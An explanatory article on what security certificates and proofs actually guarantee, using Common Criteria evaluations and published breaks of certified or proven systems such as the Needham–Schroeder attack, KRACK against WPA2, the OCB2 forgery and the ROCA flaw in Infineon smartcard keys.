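# Certified, audited and compliant systems that were later breached

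## What a security certificate says

A security certificate is an authority's statement that an examiner checked a named product or organisation against stated requirements and found that it met them. (Websites prove their identity with a different kind of certificate.) Governments, banks and companies rely on these statements because they cannot examine everything they buy. Researchers have nonetheless broken certified smartcard chips, payment terminals and voting machines, and thieves have copied card numbers from companies that had recently passed a security audit. In some cases the examiner had overlooked a flaw. In others the certificate was accurate, but the flaw was in a part of the system that the examination was not meant to cover. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a report that records no serious flaws, including people who now read outside audits of AI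 systems.

### The parties

The Common Criteria is an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of information technology products. The vendor applies for a certificate for its product. The evaluator, an accredited laboratory that the vendor usually chooses and pays, examines the product. The scheme, normally a national government body, sets the rules, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The buyer relies on the result without seeing the examination.

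These evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *SoK*, a study of how they go wrong (Patel, 2026). Vendors pay because the certificate gives them access to markets. More than thirty countries recognise it, and in the United States it determines what agencies may buy for national security systems. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the standard's first part in May 2026, so earlier certificates are based on the 2022 edition or its predecessors.

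### How an evaluation runs

The vendor first writes a Security Target, which defines the part of the product that the laboratory will examine, lists the threats the product is meant to counter, and states the vendor's claims. For common kinds of product, the requirements come from a Protection Profile, a published template for a category such as network devices. The American scheme requires a Security Target to match its Protection Profile exactly.

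The laboratory accepts some of the Security Target without checking it. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) treats the definition of the threats as "axiomatic", so the evaluation does not cover how the vendor arrived at it. Evaluators also accept assumptions about the product's surroundings. One of the standard's examples is that administrative staff do not behave maliciously.

Next the laboratory follows the vendor's manuals to put the product into its evaluated configuration, the exact settings the certificate will cover, and runs the prescribed tests. Patel, who used to do this work at an accredited American laboratory, describes much of it as making bad things happen and watching the device reject them. An evaluator might present a deliberately broken proof of identity and check that the device rejects it for the right reason, or try every encryption method listed in the Security Target.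 In one of Patel's examples, the Security Target lists twelve methods but the device supports nine, so the vendor has to amend the document.

These tests check each requirement separately, and Patel points out that none covers how features behave in combination. Features that are awkward to test also get less coverage. Some failures will occur only on a version that the vendor has modified for the laboratory, which is not the version customers receive.

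The evaluator then carries out a vulnerability analysis, acting as an attacker. The methodology volume of the Common Criteria (2022) grades attacks by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they take, from Basic through Enhanced-Basic and Moderate to High. The analysis (coded AVA_VAN) has five levels tied to these grades. At each level, evaluators search for possible weaknesses, test them, and fail the product if an attacker of the strength set for that level could exploit one.

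Evaluators are not expected to test against stronger attackers than the certificate covers. If they find a weakness that only a stronger attacker could use, the laboratory records it in its technical report as a "residual vulnerability" and the product still passes. The list of these weaknesses is unlikely to be complete, because evaluators will typically not recognise flaws that require a very strong attacker, according to FMV, the defence materiel agency behind Sweden's scheme.

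The examination as a whole also has a grade, called the evaluation assurance level (EAL). Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, and the higher ones provide more assurance but cost more.

| Level | What it adds to the level below | Vulnerability analysis | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Tests against an interface specification; a check of the manuals | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
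| EAL2 | The basic design and the developer's own test results | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage; controls on the development environment | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | The implementation itself, such as source code | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal design descriptions | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal (mathematical) model of selected security policies | AVA_VAN.5 | High |
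| EAL7 | Formal specification; evaluators confirm all of the developer's tests, not a sample | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the vendor added or raised some requirement, for example by choosing a stronger vulnerability analysis than the level requires.

An assurance level grades how thoroughly evaluators examined the vendor's claims, whatever those claims were, not how secure the product is. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier analysis of a Windows version with an EAL4 certificate. The evaluation had assumed a well-managed community of users with no hostile members, an assumption that does not hold for a computer on the internet.

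After the evaluation, the laboratory sends the scheme a technical report that records what the evaluators tried and which residual vulnerabilities they noted. This report is not published, but the public can read the certificate, the Security Target and a certification report that summarises the results.

### The claim, taken apart

According to Patel, a certificate confirms only that an accredited laboratory used the standard method to examine a specific version of the product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national scheme reviewed the work. The claim is dated. Real certificates are worded just as narrowly. One that Italy's Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale issued for a release of Commvault's data-protection software applies only to that release in its evaluated configuration. It comes with no warranty and is "not an endorsement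 of the IT product".

When a vendor releases a security patch, the operator has to choose between fixing a known vulnerability and staying on the certified version. Certification schemes have procedures for extending a certificate to a minor update, but Patel finds them slower than attackers. According to the standard, it is "probable" that previously unknown errors or vulnerabilities will be found once a product is in use. The developer may then repair the product or rewrite the Security Target to exclude the new weakness, and in either case the old evaluation results no longer apply.

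The certified configuration may be one that hardly anybody uses. The instructions for setting it up are usually in a supplement separate from the ordinary manuals, and an administrator can run a certified product for years without knowing the supplement exists.

The requirements a product is certified against can leave out its main selling point. Clavister (2025), a Swedish firewall maker, announced in March 2025 that its "AI-powered" software had earned an EAL4+ certificate. In June it clarified that the AI functions were not part of the Security Target. The standard does not forbid this, as long as the vendor does not present the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole. Buyers can still easily confuse the two, because catalogues of certified products often list the commercial product instead of the part that the laboratory examined. The Common Criteria also contains no criteria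 for judging whether an encryption algorithm is mathematically sound, and leaves that to each scheme.

According to Patel, evaluators finish an evaluation knowing a great deal about how thoroughly each area was tested, but the certificate records only that the product was certified. Patel's bench experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel makes no claim about how common these problems are. The study's points about the limits of a certificate don't need broader evidence, since most of them follow from the text of the standard.

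### Other certificates, and proofs

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard and validation programme for cryptographic modules, the chips or software libraries that encrypt data and generate keys. Accredited laboratories test whether a module implements government-approved algorithms correctly and protects its keys. The validation covers only the module, so a vendor can build a validated module into a badly designed product.

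PCI DSS is the security standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle payment-card data. It covers an organisation's networks, access rules, logs and daily procedures wherever they touch card numbers. Large merchants are assessed every year, while many smaller ones fill in a questionnaire about themselves.

Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. It gives an accountant's opinion on whether a service company, such as a cloud host, has designed its security controls as it describes them. A Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

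A mathematical security proof gives similar assurance, although no authority issues it. Cryographers write down a model of a protocol, a list of what an attacker can do, and an assumption, such as that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. They then show that anyone who broke the protocol in the model could also break the assumption. Like a certificate, the proof applies only to a particular design and a particular kind of attacker, and only if the assumption holds. Common Criteria evaluations use this technique at their highest levels, where, as Janovsky and colleagues note, the standard requires formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation.

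### Five ways to fail

Suppose a laboratory has certified that an electronic door lock can keep out a burglar with ordinary tools, but a burglar gets in anyway. The Security Target covers the bolt and keypad, running version 2 of the lock's software, on a steel door.

Perhaps the burglar got in using a phone app that also opens the lock. The vendor had left the app out of the Security Target, so no evaluator looked at it. The certificate is still true because the flaw was *outside the scope* of the evaluation.

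The burglar may instead have held a strong magnet against the door and drawn the bolt back. The lock met every requirement on drilling, picking and guessing the code, but nobody had thought to include one on magnets. The attack was *missing from the standard or model*. With a mathematical proof, the equivalent is an attacker who does something the model does not account for.

If the requirements did call for the keypad to shut down after five wrong codes, the evaluator could still miss a flaw within the scope. The laboratory might enter five wrong codes, see the keypad shut down and record a pass without ever trying to disconnect the battery. Disconnecting it resets the counter and lets a burglar keep guessing.

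A lock can also be sound when it is tested and become insecure because of a later change. The vendor may release version 3 with a new bug, the landlord may turn on a master code for the cleaners and forget about it, or a carpenter may move the lock to a plywood door.

Finally, the laboratory may have copied the figures from last year's model instead of drilling the lock, or the vendor may have sent in a specially hardened sample. In either case, the scheme certified the lock without the evidence its own rules required.

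A breach counts against the examination only if the evaluator missed a flaw within the scope or the certificate was issued without the supporting evidence. The vendor who set the scope and the buyer who did not read it are responsible for flaws outside it. Those who wrote the requirements are responsible for gaps in them, and vendors and operators are responsible for later changes.

Real cases are not always so easy to classify. If the lock's requirements had included a general duty to resist any attack within an ordinary burglar's means, a defender of the standard could argue that the laboratory should have thought of the magnet. Common Criteria vulnerability analysis contains a duty of roughly this kind, because the methodology limits the attacker's strength but not the method of attack. An evaluator may therefore see a flaw as a gap in the standard, while the people who wrote the standard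 see it as something the evaluator missed.

Different kinds of evidence about these failures support different conclusions. One opened lock proves that a certified lock can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because few people write up the locks that held. A count across all certified locks gives a frequency, but only of the flaws that somebody found and published, and it doesn't show what caused them. Learning why evaluators miss flaws requires an experiment that changes one condition, such as who pays the laboratory, keeps the others the same and compares the reports.

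## Protocols proved secure and later broken

A security proof is easier to re-examine than a laboratory evaluation, because cryptographers publish both the model and the argument. When somebody breaks a protocol that had a proof, others can reread the proof to find out why it missed the flaw. In two well-known cases, a login protocol from 1978 and the Wi-Fi standard WPA2, the model left out something relevant to the attack. In a third, the encryption method OCB2, the reasoning was wrong.

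### Needham–Schroeder and the dishonest partner

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a way for two computers on a network to confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key that decrypts it. The users also exchange nonces, random numbers that each of them makes up for a single run of the protocol. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, three messages do the work:

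1. Alice → Bob: {Na, Alice}, encrypted with Bob's key
2. Bob → Alice: {Na, Nb}, encrypted with Alice's key
3. Alice → Bob: {Nb}, encrypted with Bob's key

Na is Alice's nonce and Nb is Bob's. Only Bob can decrypt message 1, so when Na comes back, Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. Only Alice can decrypt message 2, so when Nb comes back, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

About a decade later, *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) set out a formal logic for checking arguments like this one. An analyst translates each message into a statement and then derives, rule by rule, what each party is entitled to believe. One rule, in plain English, is that if only you and Joe know a secret, any encrypted message containing it comes from Joe. The logic, known as BAN after its authors, shaped protocol research for most of the following decade. Burrows, Abadi and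 Needham also applied it to Needham's own protocol.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) appeared seventeen years after the protocol. In the attack, Alice starts an ordinary session with Charlie, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Her first message gives him her nonce, Na. Charlie encrypts Na and Alice's name for Bob, who thinks that Alice is contacting him. Bob replies with Na and his own nonce, Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read the reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She finds Na in it, takes it for Charlie's answer, and returns Nb encrypted for Charlie. Charlie sends Nb to Bob, who then believes he has a session with Alice, although she never tried to contact him. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can ask it to move £1,000 out of Alice's account and include both nonces as proof of identity.

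The attack fails if Bob includes his own name in message 2, because Alice then sees "Bob" where she expects "Charlie" and stops. In a follow-up paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe described the protocol and an intruder to a model checker, a program that searches through the possible sequences of events. The checker found the attack on the original version and none on the corrected one, for a small system with one initiator and one responder. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one.

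Lowe called the earlier proof incorrect, but Lawrence Paulson, who worked with Needham at Cambridge, describes the attack in *The Descent of BAN* as a classic case of people disagreeing about working assumptions. The traditional threat model treated all criminals as outsiders, and Charlie is an insider. Burrows and colleagues had written near the start of their paper that they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (a principal is any person or computer taking part). Their logic also assumes that whoever makes a statement believes it.

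On that reading, the model left out the attack, and readers had been given fair warning. But the warning did not cover everything that went wrong with BAN. Paulson points out that the logic ignored unencrypted information, so an analyst could "verify" a protocol that broadcast its session key unencrypted. The 1989 paper also recommended a simplification of another protocol, Otway–Rees, that would have let an intruder pose as Bob when Bob was not present.

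### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 encrypts traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi router. It belongs to IEEE 802.11, a standard more than three thousand pages long. A device joining a network goes through a "four-way handshake", in which it and the router turn a secret they already share (on a home network, one derived from the password) into a fresh session key. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe the ideal sequence:

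1. The router sends the device a new random number, along with a replay counter that helps the device to reject old messages.
2. The device picks its own random number and computes the session key from the shared secret and the two random numbers. It sends its number to the router with an integrity code, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the session key.
3. The router computes the same session key and checks the code. It then raises the replay counter and sends the device a second key, for broadcast traffic, in encrypted form and with a new integrity code.
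4. The device checks message 3, installs both keys and sends a confirmation. The router installs the session key when the confirmation arrives.

The device has derived the session key by the time it sends message 2, but it encrypts data with that key only after installing it. When it installs the key, it also sets a packet counter to its starting value. The counter goes up with every packet, and WPA2 combines it with the key so that no two packets are encrypted the same way.

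In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues at Stanford (2005) published a proof covering the handshake. They proved each part of the protocol separately, then combined the results to show that the session key stays secret and that each party is really communicating with the other, even if an attacker can tamper with messages and replay them. They added in the abstract that the proof held for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which a reader could easily have taken to include recovery from a lost message.

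Other papers reached similar conclusions by different methods. *The Security Proof of a 4-Way Handshake Protocol in IEEE 802.11i*, also from 2005, used a general framework for key-exchange protocols and found that the handshake met its definition of a secure session key. In March 2017, *A Modular Security Analysis of EAP and IEEE 802.11* (Brzuska and Jacobsen, 2017) gave a further proof that covered the standard together with the login system used on company networks. The encryption protocol that WPA2 normally uses after the handshake also had a security proof.

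### How an old key came back

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker sets up a copy of a Wi-Fi network on a different radio channel, gets a device to connect to it and relays messages between the device and the real router. This position lets the attacker block and delay messages but not read encrypted ones.

The attacker lets the first three messages through and blocks the fourth. The device has installed its keys by then and begins sending encrypted data. The router, having received no confirmation, resends message 3 with a higher replay counter, so the device accepts it as new. As the standard requires, the device then installs the same session key again and resets the packet counter. Its next packets repeat counter values that it has already used with that key. This can happen without an attacker if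 radio noise destroys message 4.

Repeated values matter because WPA2 encrypts by masking. From the key and the packet counter the device generates a stream of bits, and it combines the stream with the message using XOR, an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Call the stream k, two messages p1 and p2, and their encrypted forms c1 and c2. If the device uses the same stream twice, then

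c1 = p1 XOR k  
c2 = p2 XOR k  
c1 XOR c2 = p1 XOR p2

Combining two messages encrypted with the same stream cancels the stream out. Suppose each message is a single letter, "H" (01001000 in standard computer code) and "O" (01001111), and the stream is 10110100. The device transmits 11111100 and then 11111011. An eavesdropper who has never seen the stream combines the two transmissions and gets 00000111, which is also the difference between the two letters. If the eavesdropper guesses that the first letter was H, applying this difference to 01001000 gives 01001111, or O. Network traffic is full of packets with predictable contents, so such guesses are easy to make.

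Nonce reuse lets an attacker decrypt and replay messages under all three of WPA2's encryption protocols, and forge them under two. The severity for each product depended on how its maker had implemented the standard. The conference slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) list Windows and iOS as unaffected by the attack on the four-way handshake, though attackers could still replay broadcast traffic to them. These systems were safer because they rejected the repeated message 3, which the standard required them to accept. Linux and Android 6.0 were more vulnerable than the standard alone would have made them, because their Wi-Fi software installed an all-zero key when it received the repeated message.

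### Why the theorem was still true

The 2005 proof established that the handshake keeps the session key secret and prevents an attacker from impersonating the router or the device. Both properties still hold under KRACK. The proof's model did not include key installation, so it could not represent the attack, which makes a device install the same key twice.

Cremers and colleagues went back to the 2005 model and found three simplifications, any one of which would have hidden the attack:

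- He and colleagues did not model the properties of the encryption that uses the key, so repeated counter values had no consequences.
- They included one counter, for the broadcast key, and left out the rest. They also took that counter to go only upwards, which is not true of devices that follow the standard.
- They modelled each protocol as a straight line from the first message to the last. In the standard, a device that has finished the handshake goes back a step whenever message 3 arrives again.

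The encryption proof had a similar gap. It guaranteed security as long as no counter value repeated under one key, which the rest of the system had to ensure. The handshake proof guaranteed a secret key but did not cover how often a device would install it. In Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs*, the cryptographer Matthew Green concluded that people had examined each component closely, but apparently nobody had closely examined the two together.

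More proofs of the handshake did not reveal KRACK. According to Cremers and colleagues, no analysis before theirs by any method, including the one from March 2017, was detailed enough to capture the attack. Several proofs that leave out the same part of a protocol provide little more assurance about that part than one does.

### Patches, and a proof that could find the attack

Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a countermeasure to key reinstallation in 2017 and explained informally why it should work. The IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed the IEEE's version. A Wi-Fi device in power-saving mode misses updates to the broadcast key and receives the current key when it wakes. By combining these wake-up messages with ordinary handshake messages, an attacker could make a device install a new broadcast key and then go back to an older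 one. Vanhoef and Piessens also found the same weakness in two more of the standard's handshakes, and found that some devices accepted every replayed broadcast message. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and called for a formal model of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues modelled the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of a security property or a counterexample. Their model covers the four-way handshake, the separate handshake that renews broadcast keys, the power-saving mode and the encryption of messages. It allows any number of routers, devices and simultaneous sessions, and an attacker who controls the whole network.

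Most earlier models of this kind assumed perfect encryption, meaning that an attacker without the key learns nothing. Cremers and colleagues dropped this assumption by adding a rule that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and counter value also learns the key. Real attackers usually gain less than that, so a protocol that is secure under this rule is also safe against weaker forms of the attack.

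Tamarin found KRACK and its variants in unpatched WPA2. For the patched version, it proved that the shared secret, the session key and the broadcast keys stay secret, and that every handshake one party completes matches exactly one run by the other party with the same keys and random numbers. The proof requires about seventy intermediate results and takes around two hours on an eight-core computer. Nearly all of that time is spent on two results showing that neither the router nor the device reuses a counter value, which earlier verification of WPA2 had left out.

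Two patches were enough. A device must not reset the counter of a key it currently has installed, and it must delete the broadcast key before going to sleep. Without the first patch, the secrecy of the session key fails. The second is meant to stop devices from reinstalling old broadcast keys, which would let an attacker replay broadcast messages. Cremers and colleagues neither proved that such reinstallation is impossible nor found a way to do it, and left the question for later work.

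The 2020 paper also lists what its analysis does not cover, including the rest of the Wi-Fi standard, manufacturers' own choices, and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. One flaw outside these limits, known as Kr00k, had already been found. It caused some Wi-Fi chips to keep sending data after a device had disconnected. This behavior violates the standard, so it does not invalidate the proof. In 2021 Mathy Vanhoef published further attacks on the way Wi-Fi splits and joins packets. Some of the flaws were in the standard itself, but in features that the 2020 model had not included.

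### OCB2: an error inside the proof

OCB2 encrypts a message and attaches a tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that nobody could forge a valid tag, and ISO included it in an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitably chosen message can forge another message with a valid tag.

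The attack takes a few lines of algebra. Here E is the underlying cipher with the secret key built in, + is XOR, and L is a secret value that OCB2 computes afresh for each message. OCB2 masks successive blocks of the message with 2L, 4L and so on (multiples in a special arithmetic in which 6L = 4L + 2L). For every block except the last, it adds the mask before and after encryption. For the last block, it adds the mask only before encryption, to a number n that represents the block's length. It then encrypts the sum and adds the result to the block.

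Suppose the sender encrypts a message of two full blocks, the first of which happens to equal n, while the second is any block m that the attacker knows. The encrypted blocks are

c1 = 2L + E(2L + n)  
c2 = m + E(4L + n)

The attacker now sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext c1 + n with the tag c2 + m. Since this block is the last one, the receiver decrypts it by adding E(2L + n), which leaves 2L + n. The correct tag for a one-block message is E(6L + the decrypted block), which equals E(4L + n). This is the same as c2 + m, so the receiver accepts a message that the sender never wrote.

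Rogaway's proof relied on a theorem about the masked cipher that holds only if a mask applied to both the cipher's input and output is never also applied to the input alone. In the attack, 2L masks an ordinary block when the sender encrypts and a last block when the receiver decrypts, which violates this condition and invalidates the proof. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack from forging messages to reading them, and ISO dropped OCB2 from the standard. OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2, do not have the flaw.

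The OCB2 proof claimed to rule out forgery, so this flaw was missed within the scope, in the terms used for certificates. It went unnoticed for fourteen years, through academic review and standardisation. Software that checks each step of a proof could have caught it, because one step did not follow from the others. The same software would have accepted the WPA2 proof, because its steps were sound but its model did not cover enough of the protocol.

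### Do such proofs mislead?

Long before KRACK, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in the *Journal of Cryptology* in 2007 that the theorem-and-proof style was often of limited relevance to real security and frequently led to confusing and misleading papers. Paulson, who builds formal models himself, describes a contract-signing protocol in which a participant can cheat by waiting until the trusted third party has deleted its records of an earlier session. A model would probably give the third party unlimited storage, so the attack would fail there, but in practice its success depends on how long somebody keeps the backups.

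Green put much of the blame for KRACK on the IEEE. Its committees write standards in private meetings, and outsiders had trouble getting the documents. The Wi-Fi standard also didn't formally describe how the handshake moves from one state to the next, so programmers had to work from fragments of pseudocode. He considered the 2005 proof good and apparently correct. He thought protocols had become too complex for people to verify by hand, and that machines would have to do it.

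*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, published in the week of the disclosure by Galois, a company whose business is formal verification, defends the use of proofs. It compares software to an adhesive sheet with air bubbles under it, which a team has to press out without looking. A worker who pokes at random can tell the next one little, but a worker who has smoothed one corner can say that the corner is clear. On this view, a proof rules out a defined kind of flaw in a defined part of a system, so others can search elsewhere. The WPA2 proofs deliberately left out the behaviour behind KRACK, and a methodical attacker could have used them to decide where to look.

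Vanhoef discovered the KRACK attack on WPA2 while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code to avoid finishing another paper. He noticed the function that installs a key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice. The 2005 security proof does not seem to have guided his search. Defenders of such proofs have a stronger case when they argue that a proof rules out attacks on the properties it covers, since KRACK did not violate the properties proved in 2005.

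Galois also concedes that researchers are tempted to overstate their results. They know precisely what they have proved but worry that it will sound dull, so they write in the abstract that they have proved the protocol secure. Readers who think the proof is even slightly broader than it is can miss flaws that it doesn't cover.

Specialists also read security proofs too broadly. Vanhoef (2017) recounts in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* that an examiner at his doctoral defence in July 2016 asked whether he was sure that the WPA2 configuration he recommended was secure. He answered that it seemed so, because there had been no attacks in fourteen years and it was "proven secure". If a specialist in breaking Wi-Fi protocols read the proof that broadly, the companies and standards bodies relying on WPA2 probably did too.

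## Laboratory attacks on certified security chips

The technical report on a certified chip is not public, so outsiders who want to check the certification have to buy the chip and attack it.

A security chip, or secure element, is a small processor that generates secret keys and uses them without ever releasing them. Bank cards, passports, login tokens and most computers contain one. In computers, it takes the form of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which protects the start-up process and often the disk encryption. Because a thief can get physical access to such a chip, vendors usually have it evaluated at AVA_VAN.5, the top level of vulnerability analysis. Infineon, a German company, is one of the largest makers of these chips. Researchers have twice found serious flaws in Infineon chips that had passed such evaluations, in attacks known as ROCA (2017) and EUCLEAK (2024).

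### A pattern in the primes

RSA is a method of encrypting and signing data. The owner of a key picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can forge the owner's signature and read messages encrypted for the owner. No known method can factor a 2048-bit N (about 617 digits) in a practical time if the primes are random.

Finding large primes is slow for a smartcard, because it has to test many candidates and reject most of them. Infineon's software library used a shortcut named Fast Prime, which researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic reconstructed without seeing its code. They had been collecting keys to compare how different products generate them. *Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Svenda, 2025) reports that the collection held more than 60 million key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smartcards.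 Infineon's keys stood out because, when the researchers divided them by small primes, some remainders came up too often and others not at all.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, traced this to a formula. Every prime from the library had the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2·3·5·7 and so on), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is fixed for each range of key lengths, so only k and a differ from one prime to the next. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, so the chip avoids testing many numbers that cannot be prime.

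In a small example where M is 210 (2·3·5·7), an ordinary prime above 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M. Primes built by the formula can leave only 12, because the remainders of successive powers of 65537 repeat after 1, 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109 and 173. Two such primes are 227, which is 210 + 17, and 503, which is 2·210 + 83.

The pattern remains when the chip multiplies its two primes, because the product of two powers of 65537 is also a power of 65537. For example, 227 times 503 is 114,181, which leaves a remainder of 151 when divided by 210, and 151 is also on the list. Someone who sees only the public key can therefore tell where it came from. If M were 210, one unrelated key in four would pass this test by chance. The real M is far larger, and for 512-bit keys Nemec and colleagues calculated the chance of a false match as 1 in 2^154. Their test takes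 microseconds. It recognised all of 3 million keys from Infineon's library and flagged none of a million from OpenSSL, a common software library.

### From the pattern to the private key

Infineon's formula also leaves only 99 bits to guess in each 256-bit prime of a 512-bit key, 37 in k and 62 in a. Longer keys still have too many possibilities to try one by one, so the researchers combined guessing with a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith, which recovers a whole prime from partial knowledge amounting to at least half of its bits. Knowing the remainder when p is divided by M counts as knowing as many bits as M has. The attacker guesses a, calculates that remainder, uses Coppersmith's method to look for k, and repeats this with the next a until the resulting p divides N.

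For a 2048-bit key, this simple version would take around 2^255 guesses. But M then has 971 bits and Coppersmith's method needs only 512, so the attacker can remove some of the small primes from M, and the formula still holds. In the toy case, removing the 7 leaves 30, and the powers of 65537 reach 4 remainders instead of 12. Nemec and colleagues searched for the removals that saved the most guesses for the fewest bits lost, and reduced the 2048-bit attack to about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

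Their worst-case estimates are below. On average an attack takes half as long.

| Key length (bits) | Guesses | Time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 600,000 | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 | 550 million | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 21 billion | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | about 2^99 | 2.8 × 10^25 years | out of reach |
| 4096 | about 2^55 | 1.3 billion years | $366 billion |

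The guesses can be divided among machines, so a thousand cores would factor a 2048-bit key in under two months. 3072-bit keys are safer than 4096-bit ones. They use the same M as 2048-bit keys, but Coppersmith's method needs 768 bits for them, so the attacker can remove very little from M.

The researchers factored randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits. For 2048-bit keys, they generated 137,000 on a card, used the private values to identify the 24 that could be factored soonest, and attacked only those. The full cost for a 2048-bit key is therefore an extrapolation, which soon turned out to be on the high side. In early November 2017, an independent team produced a more successful attack from summary details of the original, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Infineon RSA library does not properly generate RSA key pairs* (2017).

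### What had been certified

The library was in devices with FIPS 140-2 validations and Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, some dating from 2012 or earlier. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which runs the German certification scheme, certified the library, including Fast Prime. Infineon's TPMs, which used the same shortcut, were certified at EAL4.

Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* dates the foundations of Fast Prime to 2000 and its first use to about ten years later, "after thorough reviews". The company knew of no mathematical weakness, and the certification process found none. Infineon attributed the discovery of the weakness to advanced mathematical methods that the Czech team had developed.

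An evaluation laboratory could have detected the problem with a much simpler test than the factoring attack. Nemec and colleagues first noticed it by generating keys on the cards and counting remainders. Ordinary functional tests would not have found it, since the numbers were prime and the keys worked. The researchers also noticed that Infineon's Fast Prime resembled a method for smartcards published by Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier. Joye and Paillier's method, which does not have the flaw, seemed to differ mainly in picking a random number where Infineon always used 65537.

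Bernstein, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards*, recovered 184 private keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens, whose government had issued the smartcards as digital identification. Some of those cards had faulty random number generators. Of the recovered keys, 103 shared a prime with another key, which a simple calculation reveals. For the other 81, the researchers worked out how the generators were failing and used Coppersmith's method to recover the missing parts of the primes. The cause was different from ROCA's, but it was public knowledge four years before ROCA that certified cards could produce weak keys and that Coppersmith's method could break them.

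Evaluators may not have had the source code. Nemec and colleagues write that Infineon supplied the library only in compiled form, even for certification, but Thomas Roche, who discovered EUCLEAK, says that Common Criteria laboratories do see the source code. Both could be right if Nemec and colleagues are referring to card makers, who build on a certified chip and have the finished card certified separately. Either way, Nemec's Czech team found the flaw with less access than any laboratory had.

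ROCA is best classed as a flaw that the evaluation missed within its scope, because it was in a function that the BSI had certified. The Common Criteria leaves the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms to the certification scheme, and the scheme had approved Infineon's library.

### Estonia's identity cards

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Estonia had more to lose than most countries because its residents use their identity cards to log in and sign documents for thousands of public and commercial services. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards issued since October 2014, in a country of 1.3 million people. The government heard about it only on 30 August, from the researchers. A representative of Gemalto, which manufactured the cards, claimed to have told two Estonian agencies on 15 June. ERR News' *Ratas*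 reports that the prime minister denied this.

On 5 September, Estonia's Information System Authority announced in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) that the risk was theoretical and that nobody's identity appeared to have been misused. The exposure was easy to confirm because Estonia lets anyone look up citizens' public keys. Nemec and colleagues found 71,417 vulnerable keys in a random sample of 130,152 citizens. All 4,414 keys they checked from the e-residency programme, which gives foreigners a digital identity, were also vulnerable.

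Replacing every card would have taken a long time, but Estonia could update them instead because they contained more than one cryptographic library and their holders could install updates over the internet. Engineers moved the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography, which ROCA does not affect. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, most of the time was spent developing and testing the new software and getting online services to accept the new keys.

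The update came out on 25 October. On 3 November the police, who issue the cards, suspended the digital credentials on 760,000 of them until their holders updated them, either at home or at a police service point. About 330,000 holders had done so by 8 December, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Cards that still had the old keys on 1 April 2018 would lose their credentials permanently.

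The Estonian Information System Authority concluded in its later review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), that both channels it had relied on for warnings, vendors and international notification systems, had failed. The notification systems seemed designed for incidents that had already done harm. A government can search public certificates for products that contain a flawed library only after someone has told it about the flaw.

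The review estimated that a billion or more chips were affected worldwide, while Nemec and colleagues estimated at least tens of millions of devices. They also found Infineon's library in the TPMs of 10 of the 41 laptop models they tested, and traced the keys of several hundred software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to it.

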